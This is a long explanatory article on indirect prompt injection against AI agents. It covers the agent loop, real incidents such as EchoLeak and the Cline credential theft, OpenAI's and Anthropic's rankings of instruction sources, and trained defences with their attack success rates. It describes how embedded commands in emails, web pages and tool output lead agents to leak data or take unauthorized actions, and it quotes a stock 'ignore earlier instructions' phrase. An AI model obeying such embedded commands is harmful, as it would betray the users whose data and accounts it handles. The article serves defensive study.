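# How AI assistants refuse commands hidden in outside content and record what they do

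## How text in an email or web page can command an AI assistant

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model connected to software that lets it read data and use tools. A user can ask it to go through a mailbox, search the web or edit files, and it carries out the steps by itself. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes a command into text that the model will read, hoping the model will obey it as though it came from the developer or the user. Security researchers have known of the problem since 2022, and it has become more serious because developers have connected models to email, company documents and the systems that publish software.

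### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To send an email, it needs a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output for the harness to run a certain function with certain arguments. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting cycle, known as the agent loop, and illustrate the danger with an office task. A user asks the assistant to summarize recent emails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. If nothing goes wrong, the loop runs roughly as follows.

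1. The harness assembles a conversation. It opens with a system message, in which the developer sets out how the assistant should behave, and continues with the user's request. Descriptions of the available tools go with it, here one tool for searching the mailbox and one for sending mail.
2. The harness sends all of this to the model. The model can return a final answer or a tool call, and in this case it returns a call to search the mailbox for Project X.
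3. The harness runs the search and adds the result, the text of several emails, to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation, now longer, to the model again. The model writes a summary and requests a call to the mail tool, with the manager's address as the recipient.
5. The harness sends the mail, adds a confirmation to the conversation and queries the model once more. The model returns a closing message for the user, and the loop stops.

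The model can act on the mailbox only by sending requests to the harness, which decides whether to run them. In the simplest design, the harness runs every request. Costa and colleagues formalize this with a planner, the part of the assistant that chooses the next action. A planner takes the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. Their "basic planner" adds every message to the history, passes the full history to the model, and turns any tool call in the model's output directly into an action.

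A tool can be treated as a function *f* that takes the current state of the data, *d*, and some arguments, and returns a new state, *d′*, and a result: *f*(*d*, arguments) = (*d′*, result). An attacker who can write into *d*, for instance by sending the user an email, can get text into a result, which goes back to the model. If the model obeys that text, the attacker has chosen a later tool call and the state of the data after it.

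### Why the model cannot tell a command from the material it is reading

Suppose an attacker sent one of the emails in step 3, and it tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker's address. This is an embedded command, an instruction contained in outside content. Outside content means any text or images the assistant reads that neither its developer nor its user wrote as an instruction to it. In step 4, the model may request a call to the mail tool with the attacker's address in place of the manager's. This call looks like any other to the harness because it names a tool the assistant may use and its arguments have the right form. The model may then send the summary as well, so the user sees a finished task and has no reason to look further.

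The harness marks each message with the role of its producer (system, user, assistant or tool). But before the model processes the messages, the harness joins them into a single string, and the role marks become part of that string. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that precedes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it has only one input and all it does is predict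 the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete cure of the same kind.

The term "prompt injection" comes from a comparison with SQL injection. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". That same month a Twitter user asked whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on the GPT-3 model, and called it a "prompt injection" attack. The programmer Simon Willison popularized the term that September. Early demonstrations were mostly harmless. In a typical one, a translation service was given a sentence with instructions to ignore the translation request and print something else, and it printed the other text.

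These were cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types a command into the assistant's own input to target the developer's instructions. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the command comes from outside content, and demonstrated it on several systems, including GPT-4. Here the user is usually the victim and may never see the command. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, unnoticed by human readers, that tells the recruiter's model to approve the application for interview.

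David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", an established computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to limit the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Gavish (2026), who works at a company that sells such assistants, takes a similar view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Both claims are about the model. The harness is ordinary code, which can refuse to run a tool call even if the email has led the model to request it. Costa and colleagues base their case on this point.

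An assistant cannot solve this problem by ignoring everything it reads, because some requests require it to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do application. The text of the to-do list then has to influence which tools the assistant calls. The developer must decide whose words may steer the assistant, and how far, before any defence can enforce that decision.

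### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, and a claim that a defence works means little without one. Costa and colleagues state the usual one for indirect prompt injection. They trust the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. They also assume that all of these are public, so a defence may not depend on keeping the developer's instructions secret. The attacker cannot watch the exchange between harness and model, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. For example, a search of the public web may leave visible traces in a website's visitor statistics, so it can leak information as well as retrieve it.

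Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI services that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and how well the technique worked varied between assistants and over time. Under the usual threat model, this is not an attack through outside content, because the command arrives as a message from the user, so a defence that trusts every user message would let it through.

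Some attackers want data, as in the Project X example. Some want the assistant to take an unauthorized action. The worst of these are consequential actions, such as making a payment or sending a message, whose effects matter outside the conversation. Others want to change the answer the user receives, like the job applicant or the companies in Microsoft's sample. Still others want to waste resources by making the assistant take extra steps or call expensive tools.

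Google searched for prompt injections on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, had the Gemini model classify the hits, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were harmless articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, a page that lured AI readers to an endless stream of text, a few attempts to steal data, and commands to delete every file on the user's machine. Malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though the methods were crude and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. A search for known phrases will mostly find crude attacks, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, so the results are weak evidence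 of what a skilled attacker sends to a chosen target.

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions. The emails were designed to manipulate the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant at once (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

### Documented cases

The best-known case of 2025 closely resembles the Project X example. It involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. In the case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that a single crafted email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything, and that the email got past a classifier Microsoft had installed to catch such attacks. Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, in an entry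 reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had a fix out by June, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

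Willison traces such leaks to three conditions combined: the system can reach private data, it reads text an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. The Project X assistant meets all three as soon as it can read a mailbox and send mail, both of which its job requires.

In the second case, someone did exploit the weakness. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, hosts its code on GitHub, where the public can file problem reports. In December 2025 it set up a separate agent to sort these reports and let the agent run commands on its host machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write text that the agent would read. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that this created a prompt injection vulnerability that could give an attacker its publishing credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the vulnerability on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan went public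 on February 9, and it then missed one credential when replacing them. On February 17 an outsider used that credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed an unrelated but harmless program on users' machines. The *Post-mortem* does not explain how the outsider got the credential. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an analysis of the incident, says it was stolen in late January and attributes the theft, with high confidence, to prompt injection through the titles of problem reports.

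Outside content can also come from a supplier that the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned text addressed to AI agents in response to ordinary queries, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text asked the agent to send back the user's login name and IP address, the agent's own instructions and a list of the tools it could use. The company confirmed this, called it a measure against automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. The connection had a valid certificate, but a certificate proves only where a message came from, not whether an assistant should follow its instructions. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no sign that any agent did. But Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data, and customers whose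 assistants kept no log could not find out for themselves.

### Two questions for any design

Cline was better able to work out what had happened, because it could compare every release from the eight weeks of exposure with its source code or with the logged, authorized runs that had produced them. That let it establish that only one release was illegitimate. The builder of an assistant faces the same two questions: whether the assistant refused the embedded command, and whether someone can later establish what happened from an audit trail. An audit trail is the ordered record of what the assistant read, decided and did, and of what it was refused.

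Researchers usually answer the first question with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved. They also need to measure utility, the share of the user's tasks that the assistant completes correctly, because an assistant that refuses to open any email will never obey a malicious one. Suppose testers run the Project X task 100 times with the malicious email in the mailbox. If the attacker receives the stolen message in 20 runs and the manager receives a correct summary in 90, the attack success rate is 20 percent and the utility is 90 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because both things happened in at least ten runs. The attack success rate also depends heavily on which attempts the testers count. A defence may stop all 100 copies of an email written before the defence existed and still fail against an adaptive attack,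 one that the attacker has adjusted to that defence.

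## Which instructions an assistant should obey

"Send this summary to Dana" is an instruction to follow when the user types it, but an embedded command when it arrives in a stranger's email. The difference depends on who wrote the words and whether that person has authority, meaning the standing to direct what the assistant does. Judging by wording misses this difference and also produces false alarms, as it did in Google's search of the public web. A developer who wants an assistant to refuse embedded commands therefore needs a ranking of sources.

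### How OpenAI ranks sources

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the edition of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or sends in system messages.
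3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model. (In the Spec, system messages come only from OpenAI, and developers have a role of their own.)
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as tone, that give way even to hints from context.
6. No authority: tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text, images and files inside any message.

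The model should first collect candidate instructions, which can come only from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake, and follow the rest. It should treat a command on a web page as information about what the page contains, not as a candidate, unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the page.

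The assistant's own messages rank last, so if an email leads the model to write that it will forward the whole mailbox, that statement does not authorize the forwarding. OpenAI also wants the model to disregard lower-ranked text that tries to reinterpret higher-ranked rules, whether through orders, moral appeals or arguments that the rules permit the action.

The scheme depends on knowing where text came from, and a message's role is imperfect evidence of that. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes a list of productivity tips without quotation marks and asks for an email summarizing them. The list ends with a request to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The whole message has the user role, but the model should infer which part was pasted, write the summary, and ask whether the user meant the last line. The prefilled prompts that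 Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are harder to handle because the user wrote none of the message.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, had a nearly identical rule on quoted text, files and tool outputs, which Mowshowitz quotes in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That version ranked tools below the user, while the 2025 edition lists them under "no authority".

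All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and says it is usually written up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. OpenAI trains models to follow the ranking, which researchers call an instruction hierarchy, but a published rule is not evidence that a given model follows it.

### The revision of October 2026

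OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI organized the edition around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, now comes under "faithfulness to human intent".

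Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", which implies that outside content still has no authority by default. The new list of risks supports this reading because it lists third-party manipulation separately. In 2025, OpenAI had treated such manipulation as one cause of "misaligned goals", alongside simple misunderstandings.

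The 2025 edition had a root rule that the model should keep side effects small and prefer steps it can undo. The new edition may weaken this safeguard by making it a user-level principle, which a user or developer can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. An email still cannot set the rule aside, but if a developer does so for convenience, the assistant loses a reason to be cautious when an email misleads it.

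The new edition also covers memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a model treats a planted memory as such a preference, the user's explicit requests should override it. The memory could still affect the answer when the user has stated no preference.

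### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models. It names three "principals", which The Decoder describes as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The sender of an email is none of these, so the two companies' basic positions are much the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in method. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action where rules would fail. Anthropic keeps only some absolute prohibitions. OpenAI favors explicit rules, arguing that they make behavior more predictable and let outsiders tell a bug from an intended feature. Mowshowitz thinks the revision has, if anything, widened the contrast.

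The gap is smaller for outside content than this suggests, because in 2025 OpenAI also told its models to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" when handling instructions in tool outputs. A fixed rule is easier to test. A model that uses judgment can handle a to-do list, but an attacker can try to manipulate that judgment.

### Why "never act on outside content" is the wrong rule

A simpler rule would be that an assistant should never act on outside content at all. The argument for it runs as follows:

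- Outside content carries no authority of its own.
- An assistant should act only on authority.
- Therefore an assistant should never act on outside content.

Both premises are reasonable. Anyone can send an email, so an email cannot give itself authority. An assistant that pursued goals nobody had given it would be dangerous even without attackers. But the conclusion follows only if nobody with authority ever lends it to outside content, and users do so all the time. The premises support the narrower rule that an assistant should never obey outside content merely because it contains instructions.

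The phrase "act on" can also be read too broadly. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the assistant uses the prices on a web page to decide which flight to book. It is using the prices as information, not obeying a command. A rule that banned this would make it pointless for the assistant to read web pages.

A user who asks an assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do application has explicitly delegated authority to the list. This poses little risk if the user wrote every item, but if colleagues or other programs can add items, the user has delegated authority to them too, perhaps without realizing it. The user plainly had in mind items like "order printer paper", not "send the customer database to this address". Under the 2025 Spec, only unquoted text from someone in the chain of command can delegate authority. On a strict reading, an item that tells the assistant to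 follow the instructions on a linked web page therefore cannot pass its own delegated authority on to that page.

When a user asks an assistant to pay a bill as the attached file directs, the file has to supply the payee, the amount and the account number. The user has authorized the assistant to follow the file only for those details of that payment. A line in the same file asking for a password change falls outside the request. A forged account number is harder to deal with because it appears where the user told the assistant to look. The assistant has permission to use the number in the file, but that doesn't make the number genuine. KIberblick describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This helps only when the user has paid the supplier before.

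Programmers often keep directions for working on a project in a file named AGENTS.md or README in its repository, the folder that holds the project's code. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature rarely mentions this file but expects the assistant to follow it. OpenAI calls this implicit delegation. It considers an AGENTS.md file in the current project more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and would give a random web page no trust at all. The level of trust depends on how much the user knows about the file and controls its contents. An AGENTS.md file in a repository the user just downloaded from a stranger therefore deserves much less trust than its name and location suggest.

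Costa and colleagues consider a user who asks an assistant to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Because the user made the event depend on such a request, the sender can decide whether an event is created, when it takes place and who attends, but nothing else. If the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should do no more with the same email than report in a sentence that the sender wants to meet.

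Suppose an email falsely says that Project X has passed its safety tests, and the assistant repeats this in a summary for the manager. A rule about whose commands to obey doesn't apply, because the email contains no command and the assistant did what the user asked. The assistant can attribute the claim to its sender or check it against another source. Beyond that, the developer has to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares injection to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or secrets, and proposes systems that limit the impact of manipulation "even if it succeeds". Costa and colleagues discuss a related case, in which an email instructs a summarizing model to return an empty summary. They point out that a stricter policy could require the text of an outgoing message to be trusted too. Such a policy would also prevent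 the assistant from sending anyone an honest summary of outside email.

### How far a delegation reaches

A developer's delegation may cover only some of the instructions in a text. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a customer service assistant that it may not offer free shipping. The developer then supplies a customer's communication preferences in quotation marks, to be used for style only. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of every reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should add the thank-you, which is a matter of style, but refuse the discount because granting it would exceed the delegation.

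The user's purpose also limits which instructions an assistant should follow, even when the user has explicitly told it to follow a document. OpenAI describes a hypothetical user who tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that employees edit jointly. An attacker has changed the instructions to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The user's request literally covers these steps, but they contradict the user's goal, so the assistant should question them and change nothing until the user confirms.

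Purpose is open to interpretation, so it helps to write the limits down in advance. The 2025 Spec requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must pause. OpenAI suggests storing this in a record with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost, and the latest time, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. The harness can check a tool call against such fields without interpreting anyone's intentions. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar approach for OpenAI's always-on agents, in which users define what the agents may do on their own.

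OpenAI's *Prompt injections* advises users against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. When a request is that broad, almost any command in an email can appear to be part of the task.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues make part of this precise by asking whether the data need to influence the assistant's choice of actions at all. They define a task by the user's request, the available tools, and the set *D* of states the data might be in when the assistant starts. For each state *d* in *D*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final response, and the definition leaves out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to *S*(*d*) for every *d*:

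⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, with the intersection taken over all *d* in *D*.

A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. Otherwise, it is data-dependent.

The meeting request is data-dependent. The assistant must read the emails, then create an event if the mailbox contains a request, or finish if it doesn't. No sequence of actions is correct for both mailboxes, so the intersection of their sets of correct sequences is empty.

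By contrast, Costa and colleagues classify "read the top three emails and send them as a Slack message" as data-independent. The emails differ between mailboxes, but the assistant can make the same two calls every time if the second call refers to "the result of the first call" and the harness fills in the text. Sending a summary also counts as data-independent, provided the assistant can call a separate model without tools to write the summary. The classification therefore depends on which tools are available, and on treating a reference to the emails as the same argument whatever the emails contain.

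The distinction matters for security because an assistant can plan a data-independent task before it reads anything a stranger wrote. An assistant that reads first and plans later remains exposed to attack even on such a task. For a data-dependent task, the risk depends on how much information the planner needs. It needs only one bit, yes or no, to decide whether to create the event, which gives an attacker far less opportunity to interfere than a full email does. The to-do list requires much more information because its items can call for almost any tool.

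Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated applications, by hand. Data-dependent tasks made up 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but about 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of those in the messaging application Slack. Many of the banking tasks resemble the bill because the assistant has to read a file and follow its instructions. When the researchers barred consequential actions after the assistant had read untrusted data, most of these tasks failed, and they regard those failures as intended. Their rule tracks where data came from but ignores whether the user asked the assistant to follow the file. Data dependence shows only that a task needs the data to steer the assistant, and the user decides whether to allow that.

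### Four responses to an embedded command

An assistant that finds a command nobody has authorized can respond in four ways.

| Response | When it fits | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the command | It has no bearing on the task, and the user loses nothing by not hearing of it | The assistant finishes as if the command were absent |
| Decline and tell the user | It tries to take data or money, or gives the user reason to distrust the source | The assistant finishes and reports the command |
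| Ask the user | The user may have wanted it, and a wrong guess would be costly or hard to undo | The step in question waits for an answer |
| Stop the task | The assistant cannot finish without relying on the suspect content | The assistant ends the run and reports what it has and has not done |

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI recommends ignoring instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and asking about those that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects. In its example of an instruction to ignore, a web page includes text telling language models to add a certain link to their answers. The model should leave the link out and does not have to mention the instruction. In less clear cases, the model should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

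If an assistant had silently ignored the text Alibaba Cloud's tool was returning, it would have protected its user's data, but the user would have kept trusting the tool.

Asking the user also has drawbacks. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests tire people out and expose them to social engineering, and OpenAI worries that users will start approving everything out of habit. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the user has information the assistant lacks, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks. But an assistant should refuse to send the mailbox to an unknown address rather than ask, because a tired user might say yes.

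Stopping is the safest response to any single attack, but it lets anyone who can send an email halt the assistant's work. It makes sense when the task depends on the suspect content, as when a bill's account number looks wrong and the user cannot be reached. The harness can also either end the run or block only the offending tool call. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, the run ends when a planned tool call breaks a rule. In their tests, which included their own planner, FIDES, the harness blocked only that call and reported this to the planner, which could then continue the task.

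### Refusing the user is a different matter

An assistant also refuses some requests from its own user, such as a request for help making a bomb. The user has standing to give instructions, but this one conflicts with a rule of higher authority. An assistant refuses an embedded command because whoever wrote it has no standing, and that reason applies even to a harmless command, such as one to add a link. The revised Model Spec lists "third-party manipulation" and "harmful user or developer instructions" as separate risks.

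A model can be good at refusing harmful requests from users and bad at refusing commands hidden in outside content. Users often ask an assistant to forward an email, so if a model is trained only to recognize harmful requests, nothing in that training would lead it to refuse when a stranger's email asks for the same thing. The right reply to the user also differs. The assistant should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb, but a user who asks for a summary of a mailbox containing a malicious email has done nothing wrong and should normally still get the summary.

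## Refusal by trained models and by screening models

Developers have tried to make assistants refuse embedded commands by training the assistant's own model to distinguish outside content from instructions, and by adding a second model that screens what the assistant reads or is about to do. Both defences depend on a model's judgment, so they make the assistant less likely to obey an embedded command but can't rule it out.

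### Marking outside content

The simplest defence needs no training. The harness puts a delimiter, such as a line of unusual characters, before and after each tool result, and the system message tells the model that nothing between delimiters is an instruction. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can insert a copy of it, so that the text that follows appears to be outside the tool result. In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed versions that are harder to defeat, which they called spotlighting. One marks the outside text throughout by putting a special character between all the words. Another encodes the whole text, for instance in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can still decode the text and use it, but an embedded command no longer looks like one. A weaker model makes decoding errors and loses some of the content.

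A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the real request is the last thing the model reads.

Marks alone do little to stop attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five kinds of prewritten attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in the AgentDojo test suite. The average attack success rate was 33.3 percent with no defence, 29.1 percent with spotlighting and 17.1 percent with sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that imitates the role marks of the chat format. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with GPT-4o, a larger model. Attacks succeeded 26.2 percent of the time with no defence, 27.3 percent with delimiters and 18.6 percent with the request repeated. The instruction to treat marked text as data is only text in the prompt, and the model may fail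 to follow it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers therefore tried to build the rule into the model. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy, using two kinds of generated examples. In one kind, the instructions are compatible. The researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the other kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as if the lower one were absent. The researchers treated any command embedded in a tool result as a conflict.

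Structured queries (StruQ), a method from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, combined training with marking. The harness divides the prompt into an instruction part and a data part with reserved markers, and deletes those markers from outside text so that an attacker cannot forge them. The training examples include data parts with an embedded command, each paired with an answer that ignores it. For an assistant that takes several steps, the training maximizes

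Σ log P(*aₜ* | *H′ₜ*),

where *aₜ* is the action the assistant took at step *t* in a clean run and *H′ₜ* is the same history with an attack inserted. The model learns to act on poisoned content just as it acted on clean content.

SecAlign, which Chen and others published in 2025, trains the model on both what to do and what to avoid. It pairs each poisoned input with two answers, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, and preference training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In a later method, SecOPD, the model generates its own responses to poisoned content, and a teacher model that has seen only the clean version supplies the target for each word. The model thus learns from its own mistakes as well as from recorded runs.

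Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score. He and colleagues give a typical reward as

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*),

where *U* is 1 if the assistant completed the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. An assistant that gives up when it sees a suspicious email earns nothing. But the score is crude, because an assistant that ignores the command and then stops too early gets the same zero as one that obeys it. He and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to abandon any task whose data look odd.

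They also tested several trained models against a search program that rewrote its attack up to 248 times per task. On Llama-8B, a SecAlign version trained at Meta lowered attack success from 17.5 to 12.5 percent. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD lowered it from 70 to 30 percent. The search succeeded on 92.5 percent of tasks against GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose original training includes the instruction hierarchy. Each figure comes from only 40 tasks, and the models differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. They show that a model can have this training and still be easy to hijack when the attacker can keep trying.

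### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI now automatically generates many of the attacks it uses in training. It rewarded a model called GPT-Red for finding text that made other models violate higher-priority instructions, then trained GPT-5.6 on what GPT-Red had found, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The success rate of one technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, fell from more than 95 percent against GPT-5.1 to less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also got an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office to offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents.

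OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) continues this approach and gives separate results for direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) provides the figures for the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |

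The table shows averages per attack attempt. The right-hand column matters more for an assistant that reads email, and in that column GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and these tests, which may make the models look more resistant than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out later, on November 17, so the table describes the previous generation of models.

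An outside company, Gray Swan, supplied a harder test of 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer-use and other tool-using assistants. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and access to a message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models found the board in nearly every run. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent, while Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them.

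Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 focuses on indirect injection and reports results by type of assistant. According to the blog SuperAlign, none of 200 attacks succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. An assistant that operated a desktop did much worse. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Anthropic has released newer models since, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of repeated attempts than of how current Claude models perform. They also cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures, because the two companies used different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts.

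### Does training on more attacks make a model weaker?

Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack. The article describes the PIPETTE study, whose result is narrower than this suggests.

He and colleagues tested two published programs that learn to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each against two small models on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task from the AgentDyn test suite, and kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. Against Llama-8B, the two programs had nearly equal results.

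They then retrained each model on each collection, once by imitation of correct runs and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the retrained models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column is for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own program.

| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
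|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. The gap is wide only in the first row, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other rows it is one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers picked these 40 pairs because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are high by design. The comparison includes only retrained models, so it does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

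He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the assistant that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing it. Both older programs include a bonus for variety, but the bonus measures only differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE instead measures variety by the strategies that attacks use. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the assistant, and the program condenses these descriptions into a list of strategies. A new attack earns a bonus of *S* × (1 − *E*), where *S* is 1 if it succeeds and *E*, between 0 and 1, is how fully the known strategies explain it. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three on both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it gave the strongest defence in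 every row, so having many attacks does not explain PISmith's weaker defence. The most likely explanation is that PISmith's additional attacks taught the model little new, although the collections also differ in how the programs sampled them.

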